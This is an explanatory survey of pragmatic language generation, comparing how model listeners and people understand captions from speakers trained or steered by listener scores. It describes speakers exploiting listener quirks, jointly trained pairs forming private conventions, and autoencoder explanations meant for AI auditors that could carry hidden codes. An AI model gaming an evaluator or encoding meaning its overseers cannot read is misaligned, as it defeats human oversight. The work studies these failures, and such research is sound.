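# Mismatch between model listeners and human listeners in pragmatic generation

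## How a model listener trains or steers a speaker

Pragmatic generation is the automatic production of text that serves a purpose for a reader in a particular situation. For example, a caption should let someone find one photograph among several similar ones, and a route instruction should bring a walker to the right door. A sentence can be true and well formed and still fail at this. Researchers have therefore paired the system that writes the text (the speaker) with a second trained model (the model listener), which reads the text and guesses what it was meant to convey. Text scores well when the guess is right.

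Scores from a model listener are easy to obtain, and developers use them to train speakers and to choose among their outputs. But the text is usually meant for people, who may not understand what the model scores highly. Measuring how far model and human listeners differ requires a task in which correct interpretations can be counted.

### Reference games

In a reference game, a speaker describes one item (the target) so that a listener can pick it out from other items (the distractors). Psychologists were running such games in the 1960s. *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) uses a simple version in which both players see two pictures, but only the speaker is told which is the target. The speaker describes it, the listener chooses a picture, and both win if the choice is right. Referential success is the share of games won.

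One of their targets shows an owl that wears a hat and sits in a tree. A sentence about either the hat or the tree would be true, but only the one about the tree identifies the target, because the distractor has no tree. An ordinary captioning model isn't trained to prefer that sentence, because it learns from captions that people wrote for one picture at a time. The problem has persisted since the small networks of 2016. According to *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), modern vision-language models still often fail to identify the target uniquely, while adding unnecessary detail.

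Human pairs also make mistakes. *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) paired online participants for 948 games in which one player described a colour patch and the other picked it out of three. Listeners were right 97% of the time when the three colours were far apart, 90% when one distractor was close to the target, and 83% when all three were close together. A machine speaker that people understand 83% of the time when all three colours are close does as well as a human speaker.

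### The Rational Speech Acts model

The idea of choosing words by their effect on an imagined listener has a standard mathematical form, the Rational Speech Acts model, which Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, put forward as an account of human behaviour. It starts from a literal listener, who hears an utterance u, discards every item of which u is false, and spreads belief over the rest in line with prior expectations:

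L(t|u) ∝ [u is true of t] × P(t)

Here t is a possible target, P(t) is its probability before anyone speaks, and the bracket equals 1 or 0. The speaker then prefers utterances that would lead this listener to the target. In the notation of a review by Degen (2023), *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, the rule is

S(u|t) ∝ exp(α × [log L(t|u) − cost(u)])

The cost term penalises long or awkward utterances, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best one. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows, the probability of choosing the best utterance approaches 1. At α = 1 the speaker picks u with probability proportional to L(t|u) times a factor that shrinks as u gets longer or more awkward. Engineers usually replace that factor with plausibility, the probability that an ordinary captioning model would produce u.

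Monroe and colleagues give an example with three patches. "Blue" is true of the first two, "teal" of only the second, and "dull" of the first and third. If the second patch is the target, the literal listener has a 50% chance of picking it after hearing "blue" and a 100% chance after hearing "teal", so a speaker with α = 1 and no costs says "teal" two-thirds of the time.

Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking people to bet on which word a speaker would use for a coloured shape, or on which shape a speaker meant. Average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 for bets on words and 0.99 for bets on shapes. The task involved only single words and three simple objects. Goodman and Frank (2016) observe in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* that in freer conversation people often say more than the model requires, such as "glasses and no hat" where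 "glasses" would do. This may be a sensible precaution in case the listener misses the hint.

Degen calls the literal listener a "dummy" component because it anchors the calculation in word meanings, and nobody claims that such listeners exist. Using one was harmless while researchers wrote the table of meanings by hand, since a false or meaningless phrase always scored zero. A neural listener has no such table. It returns a probability for any string of words, even one that no person has ever written, and some of those probabilities will be wrong.

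Researchers commonly build a model listener in one of two ways. Andreas and Klein trained a network directly to pick the scene a caption belongs to over a randomly drawn one. The other method inverts a captioning model with Bayes' rule. It computes how probable the caption would be for each picture in the game and guesses the picture that makes it most probable. *Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference* (Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts, 2018) illustrates this with two buses, only one of them red. A literal captioner produces "bus" and "red bus" equally often for the red bus and always "bus" for the other. Given "bus", the inverted model therefore assigns the red bus a probability of only 1/3, and a speaker model that uses this listener produces "red bus" for the red bus three times in four.

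### Reranking at generation time

The simplest use of a model listener leaves the speaker's training alone. Andreas and Klein sampled 100 captions for the target from an ordinary captioning model, scored each one, and kept the best. This is reranking. Their score for a candidate caption d was

S₀(d|t)^λ × L(t|d)^(1−λ)

where S₀ is the captioning model and λ trades fluency against informativeness. With λ = 1 the captions were fluent and generic; with λ = 0 they told the pictures apart best but read less well. The authors had people judge 1,000 sampled captions, compared settings on those judgements, and settled on λ = 0.02. That looks negligible, but sentence probabilities vary over a vast range. A caption that the captioning model finds about 22,000 times less probable than a rival (a difference of 10 in natural logarithms) loses as much as it would if the listener's probability fell from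 0.99 to about 0.81.

They then put the captions to human listeners on pairs of cartoon scenes, where guessing wins half the games.

| Speaker | All pairs | Pairs differing in one object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioning model | 64% | 53% |
| Earlier contrastive training | 69% | 58% |
| Reranking with a model listener | 81% | 68% |

The middle row shows a reimplementation of the method from *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2015). That method trains a single model to make a description probable for its target and improbable for other objects in the image. The founding result of this line of work was therefore a success with people, although they still chose wrongly about a third of the time on the hard pairs.

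Andreas and Klein also warned that optimising an imperfect listener directly might turn up sentences that produce exactly the right response from the model and "no longer bear any resemblance to human language use". Sampling candidates from a captioning model guards against this because the model rarely produces strange sentences, but the sample may also miss good ones. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues instead steered their captioner character by character. In 66% of the cases where this gave a successful caption and the ordinary captioner did not, the successful caption was absent from the ordinary captioner's 50 best, so reranking those 50 could not have found it.

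The method applies to large language models with little change. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a game in which a clue must convey a position on a scale. One language model estimates how plausible each clue is, and a prompted language model estimates the listener's probability. The speaker uses the product of the two to choose among 32 candidate clues.

### Training on the listener's score

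Reranking costs many samples for every sentence. Andreas and Klein tried to avoid that by training a second speaker to imitate the reranked captions, but it reached only 69% on their development pairs, against 83% for reranking and 66% for the ordinary captioner. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* takes a more direct route and optimises the speaker for success with an internal listener model, so that the cost of reasoning falls on training. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, write the loss for one game as

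loss = −log L(t|u), with u drawn from the speaker

If the speaker says "the red shape" and two of the shapes are red, the listener splits its probability between them and the loss is high. Saying "the red circle" lowers the loss. Over many games, the speaker shifts towards utterances that the listener resolves correctly. A listener reward is a score based on the listener's probability of success or its success rate. The listener may be fixed beforehand or learn jointly with the speaker, and this choice considerably affects how natural the language stays.

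The loss as written has no plausibility term. A reranker can only select from the captions its captioning model has generated, whereas training changes which captions the speaker generates.

Listener rewards are in current use for training captioners. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, have a vision-language model describe an image and pass the description to a small text-only language model, which answers multiple-choice questions about the image without seeing it. The reward is the share of sampled questions it gets right:

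R(caption) = (number of correct answers) / N

The answer options are shuffled each time, and a filter keeps only questions that a vision-language model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, so guessing from the question alone rarely works. This setup resembles a reference game, with the facts of the image in place of the target.

Whether such a reward improves captions depends on who reads them. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) compared the released *CapRL* model with its base model. The captions' score rose from 70.0 to 82.6 on a question-answering benchmark but fell from −34.0 to −50.6 on a benchmark of preference judgements, where their average length grew from 131 to 403 tokens. A language model can easily search a long caption for a detail such as the colour of a frisbee, and a caption three times as long is more likely to contain it. The successor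 method, *CapRL++* (2026), adds a separate reward for length.

### Why score text with a listener at all

Older automatic measures count how many words or short phrases a text shares with human-written reference texts. Newman, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2020), in *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, object that this overlap does not test whether the text informs a reader. A good synonym scores badly, and a sentence that differs from the reference only by a "not" scores well despite meaning the opposite. They propose scoring an utterance u by −log L(target|u), the same quantity as the training loss above, where the listener L is either a person or a model.

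To test the proposal, they used the colour game and had people write descriptions of known quality: some that fitted only the target, some that fitted the target and a distractor, and some that fitted only a distractor. A good measure should rank them in that order. The correlation with the quality classes was 0.70 for human listeners' choices, 0.58 for a neural listener, 0.48 for METEOR, the best overlap measure, and 0.36 for BLEU, long a standard in machine translation.

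The model listener did better than word counting, even though it picked the right colour in only about 77% of test games, but it did worse than people. Newman and colleagues acknowledge its faults. Every failure counts against the speaker, even when the listener caused it. The neural listener was also overconfident, giving ambiguous descriptions scores near 0 or 1 when intermediate scores would have been right. Grammar doesn't affect the score, so "blue dark on click the" does as well as "click on the dark blue" if both lead to the same click.

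People wrote every description in that test, so the result supports using a model listener to grade the kind of language it learned from. A speaker trained against the listener produces a different kind of language, and the more freely the speaker can search, the less the 0.58 applies to its output.

### The listener gap

In an invented example of what can go wrong, the target is a blue circle and the distractors are a blue square and a red circle. The speaker chooses among three utterances. One is an odd phrase, such as "velvet nine of", that the model listener happens to associate strongly with blue circles. The figures are the probabilities that a listener picks the target.

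| Utterance | Model listener | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| "blue circle" | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| the odd phrase | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

A speaker that maximises the listener reward picks the odd phrase, because its training loss is 0.01, against 0.05 for "blue circle". The loss therefore falls while people go from near certainty to guessing among three items. Reranking with Andreas and Klein's weight of 0.02 would probably have avoided this, because "blue circle" wins once the captioning model assigns it about eight times the probability of the odd phrase, and for real nonsense the ratio would be far larger.

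The last column shows the listener gap, which is success with the model listener minus success with human listeners on the same text. For a whole test set, the gap is the difference between the two averages. The human listeners must do the same task as the model, and their success should be compared with their success on descriptions written by people, because a low score may only mean that the items are hard to tell apart. A gap near zero doesn't prove that the text is good, as the row for "blue" shows.

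Many published success rates come from model listeners alone. The weakest check uses the training listener, the model whose score the speaker was optimising. Testing on new games doesn't fix this, because an odd phrase that this listener takes to mean a blue circle will work in those games too. A held-out listener, which played no part in training or selecting the text, is a harder test. Wang and colleagues trained a speaker that could use only the 15 words of its small world of shapes. On new games, it succeeded 90% of the time with its training listener and 80% with a held-out one. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues also separated the two roles, training the captioner on one half of their training data and the model that graded it on the other. Even so, two listeners with similar designs and training data can make the same mistakes, and then the held-out score is too high as well.

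Mao and colleagues used a single model to write and read descriptions, and suspected that it might "communicate" better with itself than with others. Given the correct outlines of the objects in an image, the model found the right one from 81% of its own descriptions but only 61% of those written by people. The machine descriptions were shorter, which may explain part of the difference. When human judges compared 1,000 of them with human descriptions of the same objects, they rated 20% as equal or better. Because the judges gave a preference and did not have to find the object, the two results do not establish a gap between model and human listeners. Establishing one would require testing how well people can find the objects from the descriptions.

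## Captioners whose training partner understands them better than people do

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested the messages of ten machine speakers on people and on two kinds of model listener. They wanted to build a system that communicates with people, which requires learning both how to phrase things and what to mention. A model can learn phrasing from ordinary captions, which are plentiful. What to mention depends on the task, and for many tasks nobody has collected examples, so the model has to learn it from success in a game.

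### The game and its two listeners

The game uses Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 cartoon pictures with about six human captions each. The speaker and listener both see a target and one distractor, so a listener who guesses wins half the time. The evaluation uses 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 difficult ones drawn from the test pictures, and the two pictures in a difficult pair are more alike.

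They first measured how often human captions led a human listener to the right picture, with 50 rounds per condition. A randomly chosen caption of the target worked in 92% of easy games and 81% of difficult ones. When a person who could see both pictures chose the caption, the figures were 100% and 97%. A machine that writes perfect captions but ignores the distractor should therefore score about 81% on the difficult pairs, and to do much better it would have to choose captions that distinguish the target from the distractor.

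The model listener converts the message and each picture into a list of numbers and picks the picture that best matches the message. The speaker gets +1 for a correct pick and −1 for a wrong one. A joint listener learns together with the speaker. It is given the right answer after every game and adjusts, so it gets better at interpreting that one speaker's messages. The fixed listener was trained beforehand on human captions, using for each target the caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions, and was then frozen. In the first round of experiments, every game-playing speaker trained with its own joint listener, and the fixed listener was used only for testing, which made it a held-out listener.

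### From pure reward to pure captioning

The reward-only speaker starts with no English, only 100 symbols without meanings. It sends ten of them per message and learns to use them in whatever way wins games. At the other extreme, the captioning-only speaker learns to imitate human captions of single pictures and never plays the game.

Reward fine-tuning begins with the finished captioner and continues its training on the game. Because this can erase the captioner's English, one version adds a penalty for leaving the original model:

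objective = average reward − β × KL(speaker, original captioner)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both models give every next word the same probability, and grows as their probabilities differ more. β is set to 0.1. A fine-tuned speaker still receives only the target as input, but it learns about distractors indirectly because sentences that fit many pictures lose more games.

Multi-task training teaches captioning and the game at the same time, by minimising

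loss = game loss + λ × captioning loss

with λ at 0.1 or 1.

The two rerankers leave the captioner frozen. It proposes 20 captions for the target, and a small extra network, the only part of the speaker that learns from the reward, picks one. Andreas and Klein's reranker read off its listener's probabilities directly. This one finds out only whether the listener chose correctly, so in principle a person could take the listener's place. The product-of-experts reranker scores a caption s by

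score(s) = f(s, target, distractor) × p(s|target)^λ

where p is the captioner's probability and f is a learned match between the words of the caption and the two pictures taken together. With λ = 0 the captioner's probability no longer counts once the 20 candidates exist. The noisy-channel reranker uses

score(s) = q(target|s) × p(s|target)

Here q is the speaker's own small model of a listener. It compares the caption with each picture separately and computes how strongly the caption favours the target. The speaker is close to the Rational Speech Acts speaker, except that it learns its internal listener from the reward.

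### Scores with three audiences

Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgements per speaker. The table shows referential success on the difficult pairs. The last two rows are for speakers that just repeat a human caption.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.98 | not given | 0.50 |
| Captioning only, best of 20 samples | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
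| Captioning only, greedy (likeliest word each time) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning, with penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Multi-task, λ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
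| Random human caption | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Human caption with least overlap | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The reward-only speaker scores highest with its training partner and lowest with people, who do no better than chance. This is unsurprising, since it never saw English. The multi-task speakers' results are more troubling because these speakers did learn English and kept training on it. With λ = 0.1, the joint listener succeeds 94% of the time and people 71%, a listener gap of 23 points. People do better, at 78%, with the greedy captioner, which ignores the distractor, so training on the game raised the score with the joint listener but made the captions less useful to people.

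The joint listener's success alone would be a poor basis for a developer's choice of speaker. Across the nine learned speakers that produce English, human success correlates at about 0.02 with the joint listener's success and about 0.86 with the fixed listener's, as calculated from the published figures. Nine speakers is a small sample, but the difference is large, and Lazaridou and colleagues also found that the fixed listener was a significant predictor of people's choices.

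Reward training clearly caused some of the loss by damaging grammar ("it is camping camping") and word meaning (a reranker chose "the tent is in the tree" for a tent on the ground).

The rerankers did best with human listeners. Only the noisy channel, at 86%, was significantly better than the greedy captioner, and it roughly matched the least-overlapping human captions. Freezing the captioner protects grammar because the reward can't change the weights that produce sentences. But this doesn't fully explain the result, since both rerankers choose from the same kind of sample and the product of experts still has a listener gap of 11 to 13 points. The two rerankers probably differ because the noisy channel must score how well a caption fits each picture separately, while the product of experts can learn arbitrary links between words and pairs of pictures. This gives it more room to favor captions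 that only its training partner can interpret.

### Pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues use "pragmatic drift" to mean a difference between the interpretation a speaker relies on and the one a person reaches. They estimate it by the listener gap, measured with the joint listener. To test whether drift can occur without damaging the language, they had the product-of-experts reranker choose among the target's human captions, so every message was fluent English and true of the target. In the first run, the game trained only the reranker. The second run also trained the speaker's image network, and the third added the listener's.

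| Parts trained on the game | Joint listener | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Reranker and both image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

The more the two players could adapt to each other, the better they did together and the worse people did with the same speaker. The fall in people's score from 92% to 88% is small, about twice its standard error if each figure rests on 400 judgements. The change in the gap between the training partner's score and people's, from −4 to +8 points, is much harder to attribute to chance. People still did better with the worst of these speakers than with random human captions (81%), so the reward helped somewhat.

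In one test game, the speaker produced "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a human listener could only guess, but the joint listener picked the target. The paper suggests that the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow or that the target's pixels were darker, but it does not establish which.

A convention of this kind can be very simple. Suppose a speaker always writes true captions, but mentions hats when the target is the darker picture and something else when it is the lighter one. The joint listener receives the right answer after every game, so it can learn that hats mean "darker", and the speaker then earns a reward for keeping to the rule. Because the game has only two pictures, a choice between two true captions is enough to identify the target. Filters for grammar or truth can't catch this, because each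 caption is grammatical and true.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a general proof for a related game in which the listener has to rebuild what the speaker saw. Let S be the speaker, L the listener, and σ any rule that swaps texts one for one, for instance "Mike has a hat" for "Jenny is sitting". Apply the swap to everything the speaker writes and have the listener undo it before reading:

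(L ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ S) = L ∘ S

The swaps cancel out, so every score that depends only on the pair's joint behaviour stays the same, but a person who reads the swapped text at face value gets the wrong message. The same argument applies to reference games, where a jointly trained pair's success doesn't show which words stand for what. A captioning loss or a KL penalty penalizes most swaps but does little to prevent swaps among sentences that are equally likely under the captioner. The experiment with human captions involves swaps of this kind.

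People form such conventions too. Two friends may call a café "the usual place" and both know what it means because they settled on the name together. The human listeners in this study had no part in forming the convention.

Training a speaker with several partners may not force it to use a common language. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) trained populations of ten agents, which started without a language, to describe photographs of faces. When half the agents always spoke and half always listened, the population reached 95% success, but the speakers still used symbols differently because each listener had learned every speaker's private language. A shared language emerged when all agents took both roles. Jointly trained listeners can apparently adapt to a good deal of idiosyncrasy before the speaker's performance suffers.

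### Training against the fixed listener

If the problem is that the captioner and listener adapt to each other, an obvious remedy is to stop the listener from adapting. The fixed listener looked ideal for this because it had learned from human captions and its scores had closely followed people's. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore trained four of their designs again with the fixed listener supplying the reward, and they conclude that this improved the weaker models.

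The paper reports the two rounds of training separately. The next table puts them side by side, and the comparison supports a less favourable reading than the paper's. In the column headings, "joint" and "fixed" refer to the listener that supplied the reward.

| Speaker | Fixed listener's success: joint → fixed training | People's success: joint → fixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, with penalty | 0.77 → 0.81 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
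| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 0.71 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 0.68 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 0.81 → 0.93 | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| Noisy channel | 0.84 → 0.88 | 0.86 → 0.87 |

On average, the fixed listener's success rose by about 7 points and people's by about 2. In the first round, the fixed listener's success rate had equaled people's for both the multi-task speaker and the product of experts. Once the listener supplied the reward, its success rate exceeded people's by 12 points for the multi-task speaker and 7 for the product of experts. The multi-task speaker's success with people fell from 71% to 68%, which is within the margin of error, so the safest conclusion is that people gained nothing, even though the listener's success rose by 9 points. People did understand the product of experts better than before, but their gain was less than half the listener's.

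These are separate training runs of the same designs, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the change. However, a comparison with human captions supports the same conclusion. The fixed listener does worse than people on human captions, by 9 points on random captions and 5 on the least-overlapping ones. It does better than people on captions from all four speakers trained with it as their listener, though by only one point on the noisy channel. If the listener were simply better than people at reading captions, it would do better on the human captions too.

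Selection would be expected to produce this change. A speaker that searches for high scores finds informative messages, but it also finds some that the listener gets right for a bad reason, and those don't help people. The fixed listener predicted human understanding accurately on text that nobody had optimised against it, and it became less accurate on text that the speaker had optimised.

A fixed listener is still better than a joint one. The multi-task speaker's gap with its own training listener was 23 points in the joint setting and 12 in the fixed one. According to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), which uses communicative success to train language models, a fixed listener largely keeps words from changing meaning because it ties them to the original training data, but a speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's statistical quirks. One quirk is overconfidence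 on unfamiliar text, which Wang and colleagues try to reduce by averaging several listeners.

Replacing the joint listener with a fixed one improved the noisy channel's score with people by only one point, and the final gap was also only one point. For this task, then, restricting what the speaker could do with the reward mattered more than the choice of listener. The restriction has reranking's usual drawback that all 20 candidates may fail to tell the pictures apart. The paper predicts that the method will work poorly with general language models whose samples may not fit the situation at all.

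### The same problem in large pretrained models

These captioners were small networks with a vocabulary of 2,685 words. Models trained on a large part of the internet are much better at ordinary English, which might make private conventions less likely, but they can also write and decode far more complicated ones.

Some of the gap exists before any reward training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o describe one of ten invented flags, and gave the descriptions to a second copy of GPT-4o and to 15 people. With plain descriptions of up to five words, the model listener was right 97% of the time and people 85%. The speaker then had to invent a concise language and describe each flag in one word, and neither audience was given the dictionary. The model listener was right 71% of the time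 and people 43%. The gap therefore grew from 12 to 28 points as the language moved away from English, and four different model listeners averaged only 47% on the invented words. This suggests two copies of a model share associations that help one guess what the other means, though GPT-4o may also be better at the task. A developer who uses a copy of the speaker as a fixed listener may therefore start with some of the private understanding that a joint listener has to learn.

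Joint training at this scale has returned in a tool for inspecting language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, work with activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. One language model turns an activation h into an English explanation z, and a second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation. The two train together to reduce

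loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The explanations are meant for people who audit AI systems, but no person takes part in the training, and nothing in the loss requires readable text. In some early runs the explanations became garbled while the reconstruction score rose, much as in the fine-tuned captioner without a penalty. The researchers prevented this with a KL penalty and a warm start, in which both models first learn from summaries written by another language model. After that the explanations stayed readable, and the share of variance explained rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. The researchers think enough further optimisation would probably lead to hidden codes, though they haven't observed any in their runs.

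Readable text can hide a convention, as "Mike has a hat" did, so checking for one requires a second reader. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, built small writer–reader pairs of this type on synthetic stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation is known. He changed one claim at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. In all five standard training runs, the pairs had settled on false statements that the reader relied on. In the affected parts of the explanations, changing a claim worsened the partner's reconstruction for 53% to 89% of claims, compared with 8% to 23% for an independently trained reader. True claims kept their effect with the second reader, so it wasn't just weaker. In one case, the pair used words purely as a signal, in a part of the sentence about which the activation contained no information.

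Results for released large models are milder. Denamganaï swapped the readers of two natural language autoencoders, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B. An outside reader did as well as the original partner on the Qwen explanations and somewhat worse on the Gemma ones, so only the Gemma pair showed signs of a private convention. Still, neither set of explanations helped outside readers much. Denamganaï asked a language model, standing in for a person, to find the true description of a conversation among close but false variants. On a scale from 0% for seeing the variants alone to 100% for perfect performance, the model scored 12% with the Qwen explanations, about 25% with the Gemma ones, and 92% to 100% with the conversation itself. Private conventions can't be the main reason for the low scores, because the Qwen explanations did poorly without them. Training never required an explanation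 to rule out a near alternative, and the explanations mostly don't. A high score with the training partner can therefore mislead even when both readers interpret the words the same way, if the outside reader needs them for a harder task.

None of these autoencoder studies measured how well people do. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) did, and its result is the most encouraging of the group. Its speaker and listener both started from Gemma-3-12B. The listener learned to play from human captions of photographs and was then frozen while the speaker trained. The speaker described images from sets of four, with each image coming up five times per game. For every turn, it generated four descriptions and was trained to prefer the shortest one that the listener understood over any that was longer or failed.

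When the speaker played with people using photographs, success rose by 16% over the course of a game while messages became 41% shorter. With tangrams, abstract figures that have no standard names, success rose by 27% and messages became 29% shorter. People also answered faster than with speakers trained on success alone. Although the speaker's training partner was a model, it had learned to form short conventions that people could follow.

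Several features of this set-up may have kept the speaker understandable. All the training examples came from the speaker as it was before training, so the listener only compared sentences that a pretrained model would write anyway, which resembles reranking more than open-ended search. A penalty also kept the speaker's language close to the original. Human listeners saw the correct image after each guess, so they could learn a new convention as it formed, unlike the people who read "Mike has a hat". The study doesn't separate the effects of these features or include a jointly trained listener for comparison.

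## Captions read by the CLIP model and by people

A gap between model and human listeners can exist before anyone trains a speaker on a listener's score. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) found a large gap using two ready-made systems that had never played a game together. Their listener was CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. One of its networks turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector), and another does the same for a text. Training makes the two vectors similar when the image and text belong together. CLIP scores the match between a caption and an image by taking the dot product of their vectors, and in a reference game it picks the image with the highest score.

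CLIP is a convenient listener because it is public and needs no further training for this job. Besides grading finished captions, it can guide a captioner word by word or supply the reward for training one. Two studies from 2023 tried these uses, and people understood the resulting captions better than ordinary ones. In the 2022 study, however, people given captions that helped CLIP considerably did barely better than guessing.

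### Ten frames from one video

The 2022 study used ImageCoDe, a collection of reference games that Krojer and colleagues had released earlier that year. Each game has ten very similar images, either separate pictures or frames from one scene of a video. Dessì and colleagues used 1,872 games with video frames. ImageCoDe's caption writers saw all ten images and had to write a caption that singled out the target. The dataset's creators kept a caption only if other people could find the image with it.

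The machine captions came from ClipCap, which feeds CLIP's image vector into the language model GPT-2. ClipCap received only the target, so it had no information about which details would set that frame apart. Its captions averaged 11 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 23 for the human ones, and were often wrong. One read "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it". The human captions mentioned marginal details, such as a barely visible blue backpack.

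CLIP nevertheless found the target more often with the machine captions (27.9% of games) than with the human ones (17.4%). Random guessing would find it in 10% of games. Even a version of CLIP that Krojer and colleagues had adapted to the task and trained on human captions reached only 22.3% with human captions.

Dessì and colleagues then gave 1,044 of the games to 36 online workers, who saw each game once with each kind of caption.

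| Listener | Human captions | Machine captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

CLIP's 50.0% follows from the選 selection of games, which included all 522 that CLIP had won with machine captions and 522 that it had lost. The gap of 37 points therefore applies to this selection, and the gap must be smaller on ordinary ImageCoDe video games, of which CLIP won 27.9%. If people did equally well on the games CLIP won and the games it lost, their 12.8% would also hold for the full set, and the gap would be about 15 points. The published figures don't show how people's successes were distributed between the two groups, but any distribution would give a gap between 9 and 21 points.

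People scored 54.3% with human captions, whereas Krojer and colleagues had reported about 90% for ImageCoDe as a whole. Three of the 2022 study's authors tried the task and scored 52%, 56% and 76%, so the video frames seem hard to tell apart. The researchers had also replaced six workers who did badly with human captions, which may have raised the 54.3% a little.

### What CLIP could have used

When Dessì and colleagues removed every distractor except the two frames closest to the target, CLIP still chose correctly 48.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. This suggests that CLIP does more than use a vague caption to rule out frames from the far end of the scene and then guess among the rest. ClipCap was also sensitive to small changes. In 93.7% of the 678 cases in which ImageCoDe uses nearby frames of one scene as separate targets, ClipCap's captions were not all the same.

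ClipCap and CLIP share CLIP's image encoder (the network that produces the image vector), which suggests how a caption could be informative to CLIP but not to a person. Suppose the light changes slightly between two frames and shifts the image vector. ClipCap works from that vector, so the shift might change its caption from "a dog" to "a television". CLIP's text network might then place "a television" closer to the shifted vector. Neither object is in the picture, so a person learns nothing from either word, but for CLIP the choice of word could carry information about the frame. The effect would resemble a private convention that systems develop when trained together, but it would come from the shared encoder instead.

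This remains a hypothesis. Dessì and colleagues did not identify the cue, and they describe finding it as perhaps the most important direction for future work. They also tested only one captioner with one listener.

CLIP's trouble with the human captions probably has a different cause. Those captions are long and use words such as "visible", "not" and "but" much more than ClipCap's do. According to Mila's *Why Vision-Language Models Are Shortsighted*, an account of research at the Quebec AI institute, models like CLIP learn mostly from short, simple captions and so focus on early words and prominent objects. In ImageCoDe, the detail that matters may be small and come late in the sentence. CLIP would then score good human captions too low, as well as scoring bad machine captions too high.

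### Steering a captioner word by word

Fried, Ou and Krojer (2023), in *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning*, knew of this result and still chose CLIP as their listener, on the same dataset. Their captioner was OFA, one of the strongest of its time, which they trained further on ordinary captions. At each step it proposes 256 ways of continuing the caption by one token. CLIP compares every partial caption with all ten images, and its match scores, once normalised, give the probability L that a listener would pick the target. The score of a next token w is

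score(w) = L(target | caption so far, w)^λ × S(w | caption so far, target)^(1−λ)

where S is the captioner's probability. The program keeps the 16 best partial captions and repeats the step. Here λ is the weight on informativeness, whereas in Andreas and Klein's formula it was the weight on fluency.

In an invented example, the caption so far is "a table behind". The captioner gives "some" a probability of 0.30 and "green" only 0.02, but the listener's probability for the target is 0.10 after "some" and 0.40 after "green". At λ = 0.5, "some" scores higher (0.17 versus 0.09), but at λ = 0.8, "green" does (0.22 versus 0.12).

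To set λ, Fried and colleagues tried a range of values on validation games and kept the one whose captions worked best with ALBEF, another model listener. ALBEF has a different architecture from CLIP, and they had trained it on ImageCoDe's human captions. They also used ALBEF for the final automatic test on new games, so it was not strictly a held-out listener, though it had influenced only the value of λ.

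The video frames were left out because no model could identify them from captions well enough. Given human captions, ALBEF found 74.2% of the targets among static pictures and 22.7% among video frames. CLIP found 47.8% and 15.6%, respectively.

The comparison included two older methods that derive the listener from the captioner itself. One was the incremental method of Cohn-Gordon and colleagues. The other, emitter-suppressor, favors words that are probable for the target and improbable for the distractors. Fried and colleagues first used ALBEF to choose the weights for these methods too. They then ran both again with weights that made the captions about as predictable to GPT-2 as the CLIP-steered ones. These runs are labeled "fluency matched" in the table. Three people judged each caption for 100 sets of pictures.

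| Captions | ALBEF | People | Fluency rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioner | 54.2% | 48.7% | 4.80 |
| Incremental method | 64.3% | 50.7% | 2.87 |
| Emitter-suppressor | 77.5% | 54.0% | 3.59 |
| CLIP-steered | 77.3% | 65.7% | 4.07 |
| Incremental method, fluency matched | 62.9% | 53.3% | 4.23 |
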